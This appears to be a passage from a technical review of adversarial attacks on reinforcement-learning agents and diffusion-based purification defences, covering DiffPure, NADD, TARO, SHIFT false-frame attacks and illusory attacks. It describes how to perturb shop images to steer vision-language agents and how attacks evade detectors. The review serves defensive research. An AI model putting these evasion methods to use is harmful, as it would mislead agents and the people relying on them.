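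Errors in counting successes can also make an attack look stronger than it is. DiffAttack reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. Du and colleagues reran the attack, tested each saved image with 50 fresh purifications, and measured an accuracy of 61.6%. They attribute such gaps to counting an attack as successful as soon as the defence fails in one random run.

### How much of the protection is luck

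Kassis and colleagues' two scores for DiffPure give a rough idea of what randomness contributes. Under attack, about 17% of images were classified correctly after all ten purifications, and some 22% after most but not all of them. The other 61% failed the majority vote, including about 9% that failed it even without an attack. The attack therefore found a perturbation that worked on many different draws of noise for most images, though the outcome depended on the draw for a substantial minority.

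*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification (2024)* isolates the effect of randomness by giving the attacker the random numbers in advance. It concludes that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mostly because their randomness avoids the most effective attack directions, and that they have little ability to remove perturbations. The randomness still offers protection, since a real attacker normally can't predict the noise. But part of that protection is only a chance that each attempt fails, which an attacker can exploit by trying again.

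Even the remaining 40% or so applies only to attacks with a limit on each pixel. Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits how different the image looks, as measured by a neural network, instead of how much each pixel changes. Ordinary perturbations vary sharply from pixel to pixel, like the noise that diffusion models remove, but smooth changes resemble image content. Under a majority vote over 128 purifications, this attack left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. Training the classifier itself to resist pixel attacks didn't help, leaving it with 0.8% accuracy.

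Photographs are a harder case than Pong frames in one respect, because many have near neighbours that are just as plausible. But people easily recognise the attacked photographs, so the information needed for the right decision survives the attack, as it does with Pong frames. The classifier results give no reason to assume that a trained network uses that information reliably.

### Newer purifiers

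Defenders have responded by using more noise or combining several noise levels. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure and then prevents the image from drifting too far. During the early reverse steps, it mixes the diffusion model's update with a pull towards a target, which is the received image plus a random shift. The shift has a minimum length to avoid copying the attack and a maximum length to preserve the image's content.

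The ring surrounds the attacked image, however, not the true one. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by a distance of 1.74, while NADD worked best with a maximum radius between 0.4 and 1. The true image can therefore lie outside the ring, and the pull can bring back the perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues switch off the pull before the last reverse steps so that the diffusion model can finish the cleaning. When they left it on to the end, accuracy under attack was close to zero.

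On CIFAR-10, NADD kept 59.5% accuracy under PGD with 20 runs per gradient, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure in the 2023 tests. NADD uses at most 38 steps, few enough for Nguyen and colleagues to compute full gradients, which makes this a serious adaptive test. Their comparison with robust training is less convincing. Under AutoAttack, NADD scored 71.1% and the best robustly trained classifier of the same size scored 63.4%, but AutoAttack is a poor test of random defences. Under PGD, the robustly trained classifier was ahead, at 66%. If each defence is judged by its lower score, the robustly trained classifier leads by about four points.

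Nguyen and colleagues also report a record 44.2% on ImageNet, but they measured it only with AutoAttack, and a stronger attack would probably lower it. They leave attacks tailored to the extra noise and the ring to future work. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on a fast graphics processor, which is a quarter of DiffPure's time but still far too slow for an agent that acts many times a second on images of that size.

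Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, don't run the reverse process from start to finish. They repeatedly adjust the image towards a target that combines two denoised versions of it. One comes from a high noise level, so it contains less of the attack but has lost detail. The other comes from a low noise level and keeps more of both. If $u_c$ is the coarse version and $u_f$ the fine one, the target is

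$$u_c+\gamma_T\,(u_f-u_c),$$

where $\gamma_T$ sets how much detail to restore. The best value against attacks with a limit per pixel was about 1.5, which goes past the fine version.

TARO kept 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack approximated the gradient with a single step. This fell to 71.1% when Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full computation on 128 images. A variant that also learns what attacks look like kept 87.5%. These are the highest figures here for a purifier under an attack through the full computation, but there are reasons for caution. Score-Opt, an earlier purifier of this type, scored 65% under the approximate attack and 74% under the full one, so the attack meant to be stricter is not always stronger. Only the developers have tested TARO, and MimicDiffusion also had an excellent score until someone else corrected the gradient.

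### Purifying screenshots for vision-language agents

Some agents are now large vision-language models that choose actions based on screenshots. Unlike the Atari and robot policies discussed so far, they have billions of parameters, take written instructions and learn mostly from text and images instead of from a reward in one environment. An attacker can often reach them through ordinary content, such as a product photo on a shopping page.

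*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion purifiers in this setting with a procedure called AgenticPure. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. In one task, it saw a 960-by-540-pixel web-shop page with five products and had to choose the one the user asked for. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel to make the agent choose it. In the other task, TextVQA, the agent had to answer questions about photographs that contain writing. Each decision took a single step.

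Diffusion purifiers usually shrink an image to the size on which the model was trained. This makes small text unreadable, and it lowered accuracy on TextVQA by 35.7 percentage points with no attack. Lin and colleagues instead divided the image into overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels and purified each at full resolution. The loss was then 4 points when the agent took a vote over 20 purified copies, and 10.8 points with averaging over only four.

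The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer (DC), adds more noise where the vision-language model's attention is highest. The table compares its accuracy on 60 attacked shopping pages with that of simpler defences. Without a defence, the attacker's product was selected on 43 of the 60 pages.

| Defence | Points lost without an attack | Accuracy, unaware attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
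| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise of 16 grey levels | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion with one noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC with four denoising steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC with more noise outside the attended region | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The adaptive attack computed exact gradients through the diffusion model and used BPDA for JPEG. It removed most of the protection that JPEG and plain noise had provided, and about a third of DC's. Adding more noise outside the attended region raised DC's score under the adaptive attack by 23 points and slightly reduced its clean performance. Choosing where to add noise helped only a little, since DC scored 84.2% under the unaware attack without its attention mask.

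These adaptive scores are upper limits. On 20 pages, Lin and colleagues ran the attack for 180 steps instead of 60, then repeated it from a new start. Accuracy fell from 95% to 80% for diffusion with one noise level and from 97.5% to 95% for DC. They don't report this check for the noisier version of DC, so its high score could partly reflect an unfinished attack.

They also cite results from PRAC, an earlier attack on agents that choose products. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attacker took the compression into account, the rate rose to 53.3%, recovering 44% of the drop.

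An experiment on TextVQA images showed a problem similar to that of the ball in Pong. An attack that could change only the strokes of the writing succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 5% for one that changed an equal area elsewhere. The purifier's drop in performance on clean images also came almost entirely from its changes to the writing, so leaving the rest of the image unpurified would barely reduce that drop.

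### What changes over many steps

A classifier makes one decision per image, but an agent's mistake changes what it faces next. Let V and Q be the values of the policy when it acts on the true state. If the attacked agent passes through true states $s_t$ and takes actions $a_t$, its total loss is

$$V(s_0)-\tilde V(s_0)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(V(s_t)-Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

with the expectation taken over games under attack. Each term is the cost of one action, assuming that the agent plays normally afterwards. In Pong most of these costs are close to zero, and a few are about one point. The share of actions that an attack changes, which is the nearest equivalent of a classifier's error rate, can therefore be a poor guide to the damage.

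The attacker can also choose when to attack, which makes a small failure rate more serious. Suppose a perturbation gets through a random purifier on 5% of draws, independently at each step. If the attacker targets 20 moments in an episode when one wrong action would be fatal, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. An agent can lower the failure rate by voting over several purified copies of each observation, as the majority-vote tests do, but that multiplies the computation for every action.

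Errors also compound when an attack takes the agent into states that its purifier never trained on. Du and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by cleaning CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food. Accuracy was 83% without an attack and 8% under attack, compared with 91% and 35% for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. If unfamiliar observations also make an agent's purifier much easier to attack, an attack that makes a robot stumble would make the next attack easier.

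Purifiers with memory give the attacker more to work with. Let $h_t$ be the purifier's memory after step t, whether that is the hidden state of a recurrent network or a list of cleaned states. A perturbation at step t can then affect the attacker's loss n steps later, even if the later observations are true:

$$\frac{\partial L_{t+n}}{\partial\tilde s_t}=\frac{\partial L_{t+n}}{\partial h_{t+n}}\,\frac{\partial h_{t+n}}{\partial h_{t+n-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial\tilde s_t}.$$

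This covers only the path through the memory. The perturbation may also change the agent's actions and therefore later states, which the attacker would have to predict with a simulator or a learned model.

An attacker could use this to shift the remembered position gradually, or to corrupt a detector's memory until a true observation looks false. The detector would then flag the true observation at the critical moment and replace it with an estimate based on the corrupted memory.

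A learned attacker can discover such plans without gradients. If the purifier has a memory, the attacker must also observe $h_t$ or keep a memory of its own, because the true state no longer determines what the agent will do. Tests with an attacker that observes only the current state, like the one Zhang and colleagues trained in 2021, may therefore underestimate the danger.

An attacker has limited time to compute each perturbation against a live agent. Ten steps of PGD with 20 runs per gradient require 200 passes forwards and backwards through the purifier for each observation, and a game may allow only a sixtieth of a second. An attacker could avoid this limit by preparing a fixed pattern, or by training a network in advance to produce perturbations quickly. The computing time required does not justify leaving attacks optimised through the purifier out of a test.

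The tests of purifiers for reinforcement learning, listed below, have been much less demanding than those for classifiers.

| Purifier | Attacks that ignored the purifier | Attacks that took it into account |
|---|---|---|
| Frame prediction | Gradient attacks and fixed patterns | None |
| Recurrent detector and denoiser (Xiong and colleagues) | Four attacks, including a learned one | Versions of the same four, which did less damage than the originals in 23 of 40 cases |
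| Density estimation (Villanueva and colleagues) | Random noise and small shifts | None |
| TIRL autoencoder (Luu and colleagues) | Noise, gradient attacks and PA-AD | Attacks with access to the autoencoder, which removed much of its benefit |
| DP-DQN (Sun and Zheng) | Probably PGD and MinBest | Unclear for PA-AD; SHIFT in later tests |
| DMBP (Yang and Xu) | Random noise | The worst of 20 random perturbations, judged after purification |

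## Attacks that show the agent a realistic but false observation

A purifier moves observations towards valid states. If an attacker replaces the true observation with a different valid state, the false observation is already valid, so an ideal purifier returns it unchanged.

As a self-driving car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it, an attacker could edit the camera image to show an empty crossing. The value of each action would still depend on the true state.

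| True state | Brake | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the crossing | −1 | −100 |
| Empty crossing | −1 | 0 |

The edited image looks like an ordinary picture of an empty street, so the purifier passes it on and the car hits the pedestrian. A more accurate purifier doesn't help, because it reproduces the false picture more faithfully. Adding more noise doesn't help either. Given enough noise to hide the whole street, a diffusion model would generate a new street resembling those in its training data. If 5% of the crossings in that data had a pedestrian, the model would generate one about 5% of the time, whether or not anyone was there.

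The edit can also be small overall. In an 84 by 84 grey image, the pedestrian might cover 24 pixels and differ from the road by 100 grey levels. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, erasing the pedestrian changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.9, while changing every pixel by 15/255 changes it by 4.9. But the erased pixels each change by far more than a normal perturbation budget ε allows, so guarantees that depend on ε no longer apply.

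A purifier that also uses earlier observations has a better chance of recovering the true one. If the previous frame showed a pedestrian and the attack removes them from the current frame, DMBP could in principle restore them. To prevent that, the attacker has to falsify the earlier frames as well.

### Large changes that a purifier can undo

An attack can exceed the pixel budget and still fail to defeat a purifier. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, attacked Atari agents with simple image edits: changing the brightness and contrast, blurring, adding compression artefacts, and rotating, shifting or tilting the frame. These edits require no gradients or access to the policy.

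In Pong, tilting the frame so that its corners moved by at most three pixels reduced an ordinary agent's score to −20.9. A gradient attack lowered the score as much but changed the picture far more, with a perceptual distance of 0.61 against 0.01 for the tilt. This distance compares the activations that two images produce in a trained network, and it roughly matches human judgement of similarity. Not every such edit was harder to see than the gradient attack, since blurring the frame in BankHeist changed the picture more.

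Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training produces more robust agents than robust training does, but the evidence is mixed. At the strengths used in the main comparison, most edits destroyed every agent's score. Blurring was an exception in BankHeist, where it barely affected the version of SA-DQN tested but lowered the ordinary agent's score by 98%. The conclusion rests mainly on tests that varied the strength of the edits, in which some modest increases in brightness ruined a robustly trained agent's performance but barely affected an ordinary agent's.

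Purifiers handle these edits well because the edited frames contain things that never appear in the original game, such as tilted walls or a scoreboard two pixels too low. Sun and colleagues measured the following scores in Pong.

| Edit | No defence | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Blurring | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Rotation by one degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
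| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |

For larger rotations and shifts, they first fine-tuned DMBP's diffusion model on randomly rotated or shifted frames. DMBP then scored 20 and 18.8, but a defender would have to anticipate the type of edit to do this fine-tuning. None of these edits moves the ball relative to the paddles, so the frames still contain the information the agent needs.

### How SHIFT produces a false frame

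SHIFT, the attack by Sun and colleagues, changes that information. It generates false frames with a diffusion model, the same kind of model a defender can use to clean frames. The attacker first records games in an unattacked environment and trains the model to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, three things guide the generation.

- **History.** The model generates a frame that could plausibly follow the history it receives.
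- **The agent's values.** A gradient steers the frame towards a lower $Q^\pi(s_t,\pi(\tilde s_t))$. This is the value, in the true state, of the action that the agent would choose after observing the false frame. At the crossing, it favours images that make the car drive on.
- **Plausibility.** An autoencoder trained on normal frames supplies a second gradient, which lowers its reconstruction error and so keeps the frame close to normal ones.

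The attack needs the plausibility term because the attacker can't list every valid state. Sun and colleagues therefore define a realistic state as one within a fixed distance of some valid state, and use the reconstruction error as a stand-in for that distance.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so it can remove a pedestrian from a driving scene while leaving the street unchanged. In Freeway, it can add a car that makes the agent wait. SHIFT-I uses the history the agent has been shown and generates a separate course of events. For example, it might show a driving agent that its car has passed a crossing it is still approaching.

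Both versions can attack every step, or only the steps where the agent's best and worst actions differ most in value. Between attacks, SHIFT-O shows the true frame, while SHIFT-I keeps generating false frames without the value gradient, because switching back to true frames would reveal that the earlier ones were false. A SHIFT-I attack on "a quarter of steps" therefore also replaces the frames between those steps.

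The attacker needs full knowledge of the defended agent and the true state, as well as an unattacked environment for collecting training data. Sun and colleagues call SHIFT policy-agnostic because the diffusion model doesn't need retraining for each agent, but the value gradient still comes from the agent under attack. They also adjusted the gradient's strength for different games and defences.

Each false frame took about 0.2 seconds to generate on a desktop graphics card, compared with 0.02 seconds for PGD. Sun and colleagues consider this feasible for real-time use, but an Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame makes a decision every 0.067 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. Faster hardware would reduce the delay, but their driving images were only 84 by 84 grey pixels, and a realistic full-size camera image would take more computation.

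### What SHIFT did to the purifiers

The table shows average scores in two Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. The score with no attack and no defence comes first, and each cell then gives the scores under SHIFT-O at every step, SHIFT-O at a quarter of steps, and SHIFT-I at every step.

| Environment | No attack | No defence | DP-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
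| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 / −20.8 / −21.0 | −20.6 / −9.2 / −21.0 | −14.0 / −9.8 / −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 / 19.6 / 12.2 | 21.8 / 28.0 / 10.6 | 22.0 / 31.0 / 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354 / 55.0 / −318 | −116 / 64.0 / −303 | −185 / 65.4 / −302 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 / 20.8 / 6.2 | 18.8 / 17.8 / 4.8 | 20.8 / 22.8 / 6.2 |

In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 29.0 under PGD at 15/255. The fair baseline is DP-DQN's own unattacked score, which was 28.8 for the slower version in Sun and Zheng's tests, rather than the undefended agent's 34.1. Against that baseline, PGD did no damage and SHIFT-O lowered the score by about seven points. That is still a serious loss, because an agent that always moves forward scores 21.6. With either purifier, the agent did about as well as this under SHIFT-O and worse under SHIFT-I.

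The purifiers recovered about 20 points under SHIFT-O, which shouldn't be possible if every false frame is valid. The value gradient probably leaves some ordinary adversarial noise in the frame along with the false content, and the purifier removes that noise. DP-DQN had no such gain under SHIFT-I, where it scored slightly less than the undefended agent.

SHIFT also causes more damaging mistakes than a simple edit. Rotating the frame by one degree changed DP-DQN's action on 27% of steps and left it with 27.2 points. SHIFT-O changed the action on only 23% of steps but reduced the score to 21.8.

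The results were more extreme in two other Atari games, BankHeist and RoadRunner, where agents with either purifier scored less than 3% of the undefended, unattacked agent's score when SHIFT attacked every step. The clearest comparison for DMBP comes from a simulated highway with continuous controls, because Sun and colleagues also measured its score there with no attack. A PPO agent with DMBP scored 22.5 unattacked, 16.8 under the maximal action difference attack, 4.4 under SHIFT-O and 2.5 under SHIFT-I.

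The paper states that SHIFT can break all known defences. Its tests cover three robust training methods and two diffusion purifiers, but not frame prediction or Xiong and colleagues' recurrent detector and denoiser. Some of the tested defences still scored well when SHIFT-O attacked a quarter of the steps. In Doom, DP-DQN scored 64.0 and DMBP 65.4, compared with 75.4 for an undefended agent that was not attacked. These scores partly reflect a weak attack, since the undefended agent still scored 55.0 under it. In Freeway, DMBP scored 31.0 under attack.

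Attacking more often didn't always do more damage either. In Freeway, SHIFT-I reduced DMBP's score to 14.6 when it used the value gradient on a quarter of steps, but only to 19.2 when it used the gradient on every step. In Doom, DP-DQN averaged −116 under SHIFT-O with a standard deviation of 173, so its score varied widely from game to game.

The agents in these tests received one frame at a time instead of the usual stack of four. A policy that receives several frames could learn to react to inconsistencies between them, but ordinary training wouldn't teach it to.

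### How well the false frames hide

In Freeway, the autoencoder's average reconstruction error was 1.02 for SHIFT-O frames, 1.05 for SHIFT-I frames, 4.36 for PGD at 15/255 and 6.41 for a one-degree rotation. Sun and colleagues take SHIFT's lower errors as evidence that its frames are realistic, but SHIFT reduces this same autoencoder's error while generating each frame. A separate autoencoder would give a fairer test.

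The error for SHIFT's frames may even be lower than for true frames. The paper doesn't report the error for true frames, but it can be estimated from other attacks. PGD, MinBest and PA-AD at a budget of 1/255 all gave errors of 3.45 to 3.47, although a perturbation of that size can move a frame by only 0.33. Most of the error therefore probably comes from the frame itself, which would put true frames at about 3. If so, the autoencoder rebuilds SHIFT's frames about three times as accurately as real ones, and a detector that flagged unusually low errors could catch them. An attacker who knew about such a detector could aim for a normal error instead of the lowest possible one.

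Sun and colleagues also tried two detectors that measure how far brightness moves across the screen from one frame to the next. Both flagged every pixel attack at 15/255 and missed both versions of SHIFT. They also missed frames rotated by one degree, because rotating every frame by the same angle leaves the movement between frames nearly unchanged. Such detectors can pick up flickering noise, but they can miss a small object vanishing because this may move little brightness. The paper gives no false alarm rates for them.

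A third test used DIRE, a method for recognising images made by diffusion models. It passes an image through a diffusion model and measures how much the image changes. Generated images usually change less than real ones. A classifier trained on these measurements flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated frames but only 3% to 5% of SHIFT's. Sun and colleagues suspect that the value gradient pushes frames away from what the diffusion model would normally produce. The classifier was not trained on SHIFT frames, but a defender who knew about the attack could generate some for training.

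### The claimed trilemma

Sun and colleagues judge attacks by three properties. Each definition first replaces an observation with its nearest valid state.

- **Changed meaning.** The nearest valid state to the false observation is not the true state.
- **Consistency with history.** That valid state could follow the last k observations the agent received, with a probability above zero.
- **Closeness to the true trajectory.** The recent observations $o_i$ stay near the true states, so that $\sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1}\lVert o_i-s_i\rVert_2\le\delta$ for some limit δ.

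Small pixel attacks and Korkmaz's edits stay consistent with the history and close to the truth, but they don't change the meaning of the observation. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays close to the truth, but it is inconsistent with the history, as when a pedestrian vanishes between frames. SHIFT-I changes the meaning consistently, but its false observations move further and further from the truth. Sun and colleagues call this a fundamental trilemma, in which an attack can optimise only two of the three properties.

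The three properties do conflict when an attack begins in the middle of a scene. In a deterministic game with a fully visible state, only the true frame can follow a true history. But an attacker could hide the pedestrian from the moment they come into view. Each frame would then show an ordinary street, follow naturally from the one before, and match the true scene except for a small patch. This would satisfy all three properties until the pedestrian affected something else in view, for example by making another car stop. The trilemma therefore describes existing attacks rather than a limit on every attack, and the paper leaves open whether a better attack could satisfy all three.

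Consistency is also a weak requirement, because any event with a non-zero probability satisfies it. An attacker could make every crossing look empty and pass at every step. But if 5% of crossings normally have a pedestrian, the chance of meeting none in 100 independent crossings is 0.6%, so a detector that tracked many crossings could notice the pattern.

### Illusory attacks

Attacks can also match these long-run frequencies. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack illusory if it minimises the agent's return while keeping the sequences that the agent observes statistically close to normal ones:

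$$D_{KL}\big(P_{normal}\,\Vert\,P_{attacked}\big)\le\kappa .$$

P is the probability distribution over whole sequences of observations and actions. If κ is zero, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and no test based on those sequences can do better than guessing.

Their simplest example lasts one step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and the agent has to choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent then observes A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. A perfect illusory attacker always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The agent then observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. The expected return is now 1/6, so the attacker does slightly less damage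 in exchange for remaining undetectable.

Under a perfect illusory attack, the observations and the agent's own actions have the same distribution as in normal operation. A purifier that relies only on these will therefore also produce outputs with the same distribution, however long its memory. If it changed the false observations, it would make the same changes just as often when nobody was attacking.

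Franzmeyer and colleagues built such attacks for simulated control tasks whose starting states vary symmetrically around a central point. The attacker reports the mirror image of the true starting state, then simulates how an imaginary system starting there would respond to each of the agent's actions. The agent controls the imaginary system well while the real one fails.

The next table gives the agent's return, followed by the share of episodes that an automatic detector flagged. The learned illusory attack, which allows some detectability, and the conventional learned attack both have a perturbation budget of 0.2.

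| Task | No attack | Perfect illusory | Learned illusory | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 30 (3.1%) | 11 (3.7%) | 9 (100%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,205 (3.0%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,387 (100%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | 6 (2.9%) | −241 (0%) | −1,644 (100%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | 679 (3.1%) | −261 (1.6%) | −762 (95.6%) |

The perfect attack did severe damage in three of the four tasks, and the detector flagged it no more often than normal runs. On HalfCheetah, the detector never flagged the learned illusory attack, although it flagged 3.1% of normal runs. The false sequences may therefore have been more regular than real ones, and a detector could also look for that regularity.

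Ten students then watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each system was the same as one they had watched earlier. They judged it to be different in 34% of the unattacked clips, 32% of those with an illusory attack and 81% of those with a conventional learned attack. With so few participants and such short clips, the study can't rule out a modest ability to spot illusory attacks.

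A perfect illusory attack needs an accurate simulator and some uncertainty about the starting state. If the agent knows its exact starting state and the environment is deterministic, the only observation sequence consistent with its actions is the true one. Sun and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't scale to images.

SHIFT-I does something similar with images but has a weakness that perfect illusory attacks lack. When it attacks, it leaves the agent's latest action out of the history, so it can generate frames that would follow from a different action. An agent that moved up might therefore see itself staying put. The frame-prediction defence takes the agent's actions into account, so it is an obvious defence to test against SHIFT-I. It might detect the attack, but it would predict the next frame from earlier false ones, so the agent still wouldn't know the true state.

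### Possible replies

No defence published in 2026 appears to report results against SHIFT. Venkatesh and colleagues, who include two of SHIFT's creators, explicitly exclude such attacks and consider only perturbations within a fixed budget. *CIVA* (2026) studies new attacks on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, and argues that researchers need to understand strong attacks on these agents before defending them. The responses below are therefore mostly untested against SHIFT.

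**A second sensor** supplies information that isn't in the falsified image. If a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, detects a person on a crossing that looks empty to the camera, the car can brake. The attacker then has to falsify the data from both sensors consistently. This helps only if the two sensors are hard to compromise together, which isn't the case if both send their data through the same hacked computer. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite earlier attacks on systems that combine camera and lidar data, and call for better protection of the channels that carry observations. Braking whenever either sensor detects a person also increases false alarms. If each sensor independently reports a non-existent pedestrian at 1% of empty crossings, the car brakes unnecessarily at about 2% of them.

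**An occasional trusted observation** would expose SHIFT-I as soon as it arrived, because it wouldn't match the invented observations. It would also reveal a pedestrian that SHIFT-O had erased. But it has to arrive in time. If each observation has a 5% chance of being trusted and the attacker can't predict which ones are, a ten-step attack has a $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, chance of finishing without encountering one. An attacker who knows the schedule can attack between trusted observations.

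**A check for sudden disappearances** is meant to detect SHIFT-O. It would track each object and raise an alarm if one vanished without leaving the picture or passing behind something. It needs reliable object tracking, and it fails if the attacker hides the object from the start. An attacker could also wait until a passing van covers a pedestrian, then leave the pedestrian out of the observations after the van has gone.

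**Checking whether observations respond to the agent's actions** also makes attacks harder. In industrial control, an attacker may replay old recordings of normal sensor readings while damaging the plant. The controller can detect this by adding small secret variations to its actions, because a recording won't respond to them. However, SHIFT's attacker observes the agent's actions and could generate the expected response.

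Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who has to learn the system's behaviour by watching it. Their detector averages

$$\hat Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\hat V(s')$$

over many visits to each state and action, where s′ is the next state the agent observes and $\hat V$ is the estimated value of that state. In normal operation the average should be close to zero. The detector's guarantee requires the attacker's modelling errors to shift the expected value by more than $2(1+\gamma)$ times the largest error in the agent's Q-values, which is about four times that error when γ = 0.99. This must hold for every state and action, and the guarantee applies only as the number of observations grows without limit. A car may have a few seconds. An attacker who can simulate the system exactly, as a perfect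 illusory attack requires, causes no shift at all.

**Caution** doesn't require detecting anything. In the crossing example, the penalty is 1 for braking and 100 for hitting a pedestrian, so the car should brake at an apparently empty crossing if the chance of a hidden pedestrian is above 1%. A car that planned for the worst case would brake at every crossing.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested a table-based version of Sun and Zheng's cautious gridworld agent on a 5 by 5 grid, where the attacker could shift the agent's reported position by one cell. Even with no attack, the agent averaged −687, compared with 7 for ordinary Q-learning. In about 70% of episodes it was still wandering after 1,000 steps, although it typically had only three or four possible positions to consider. One cell is a large error on such a small map, but an attacker who can add or remove any object in an image leaves the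 agent with far more possibilities to consider.
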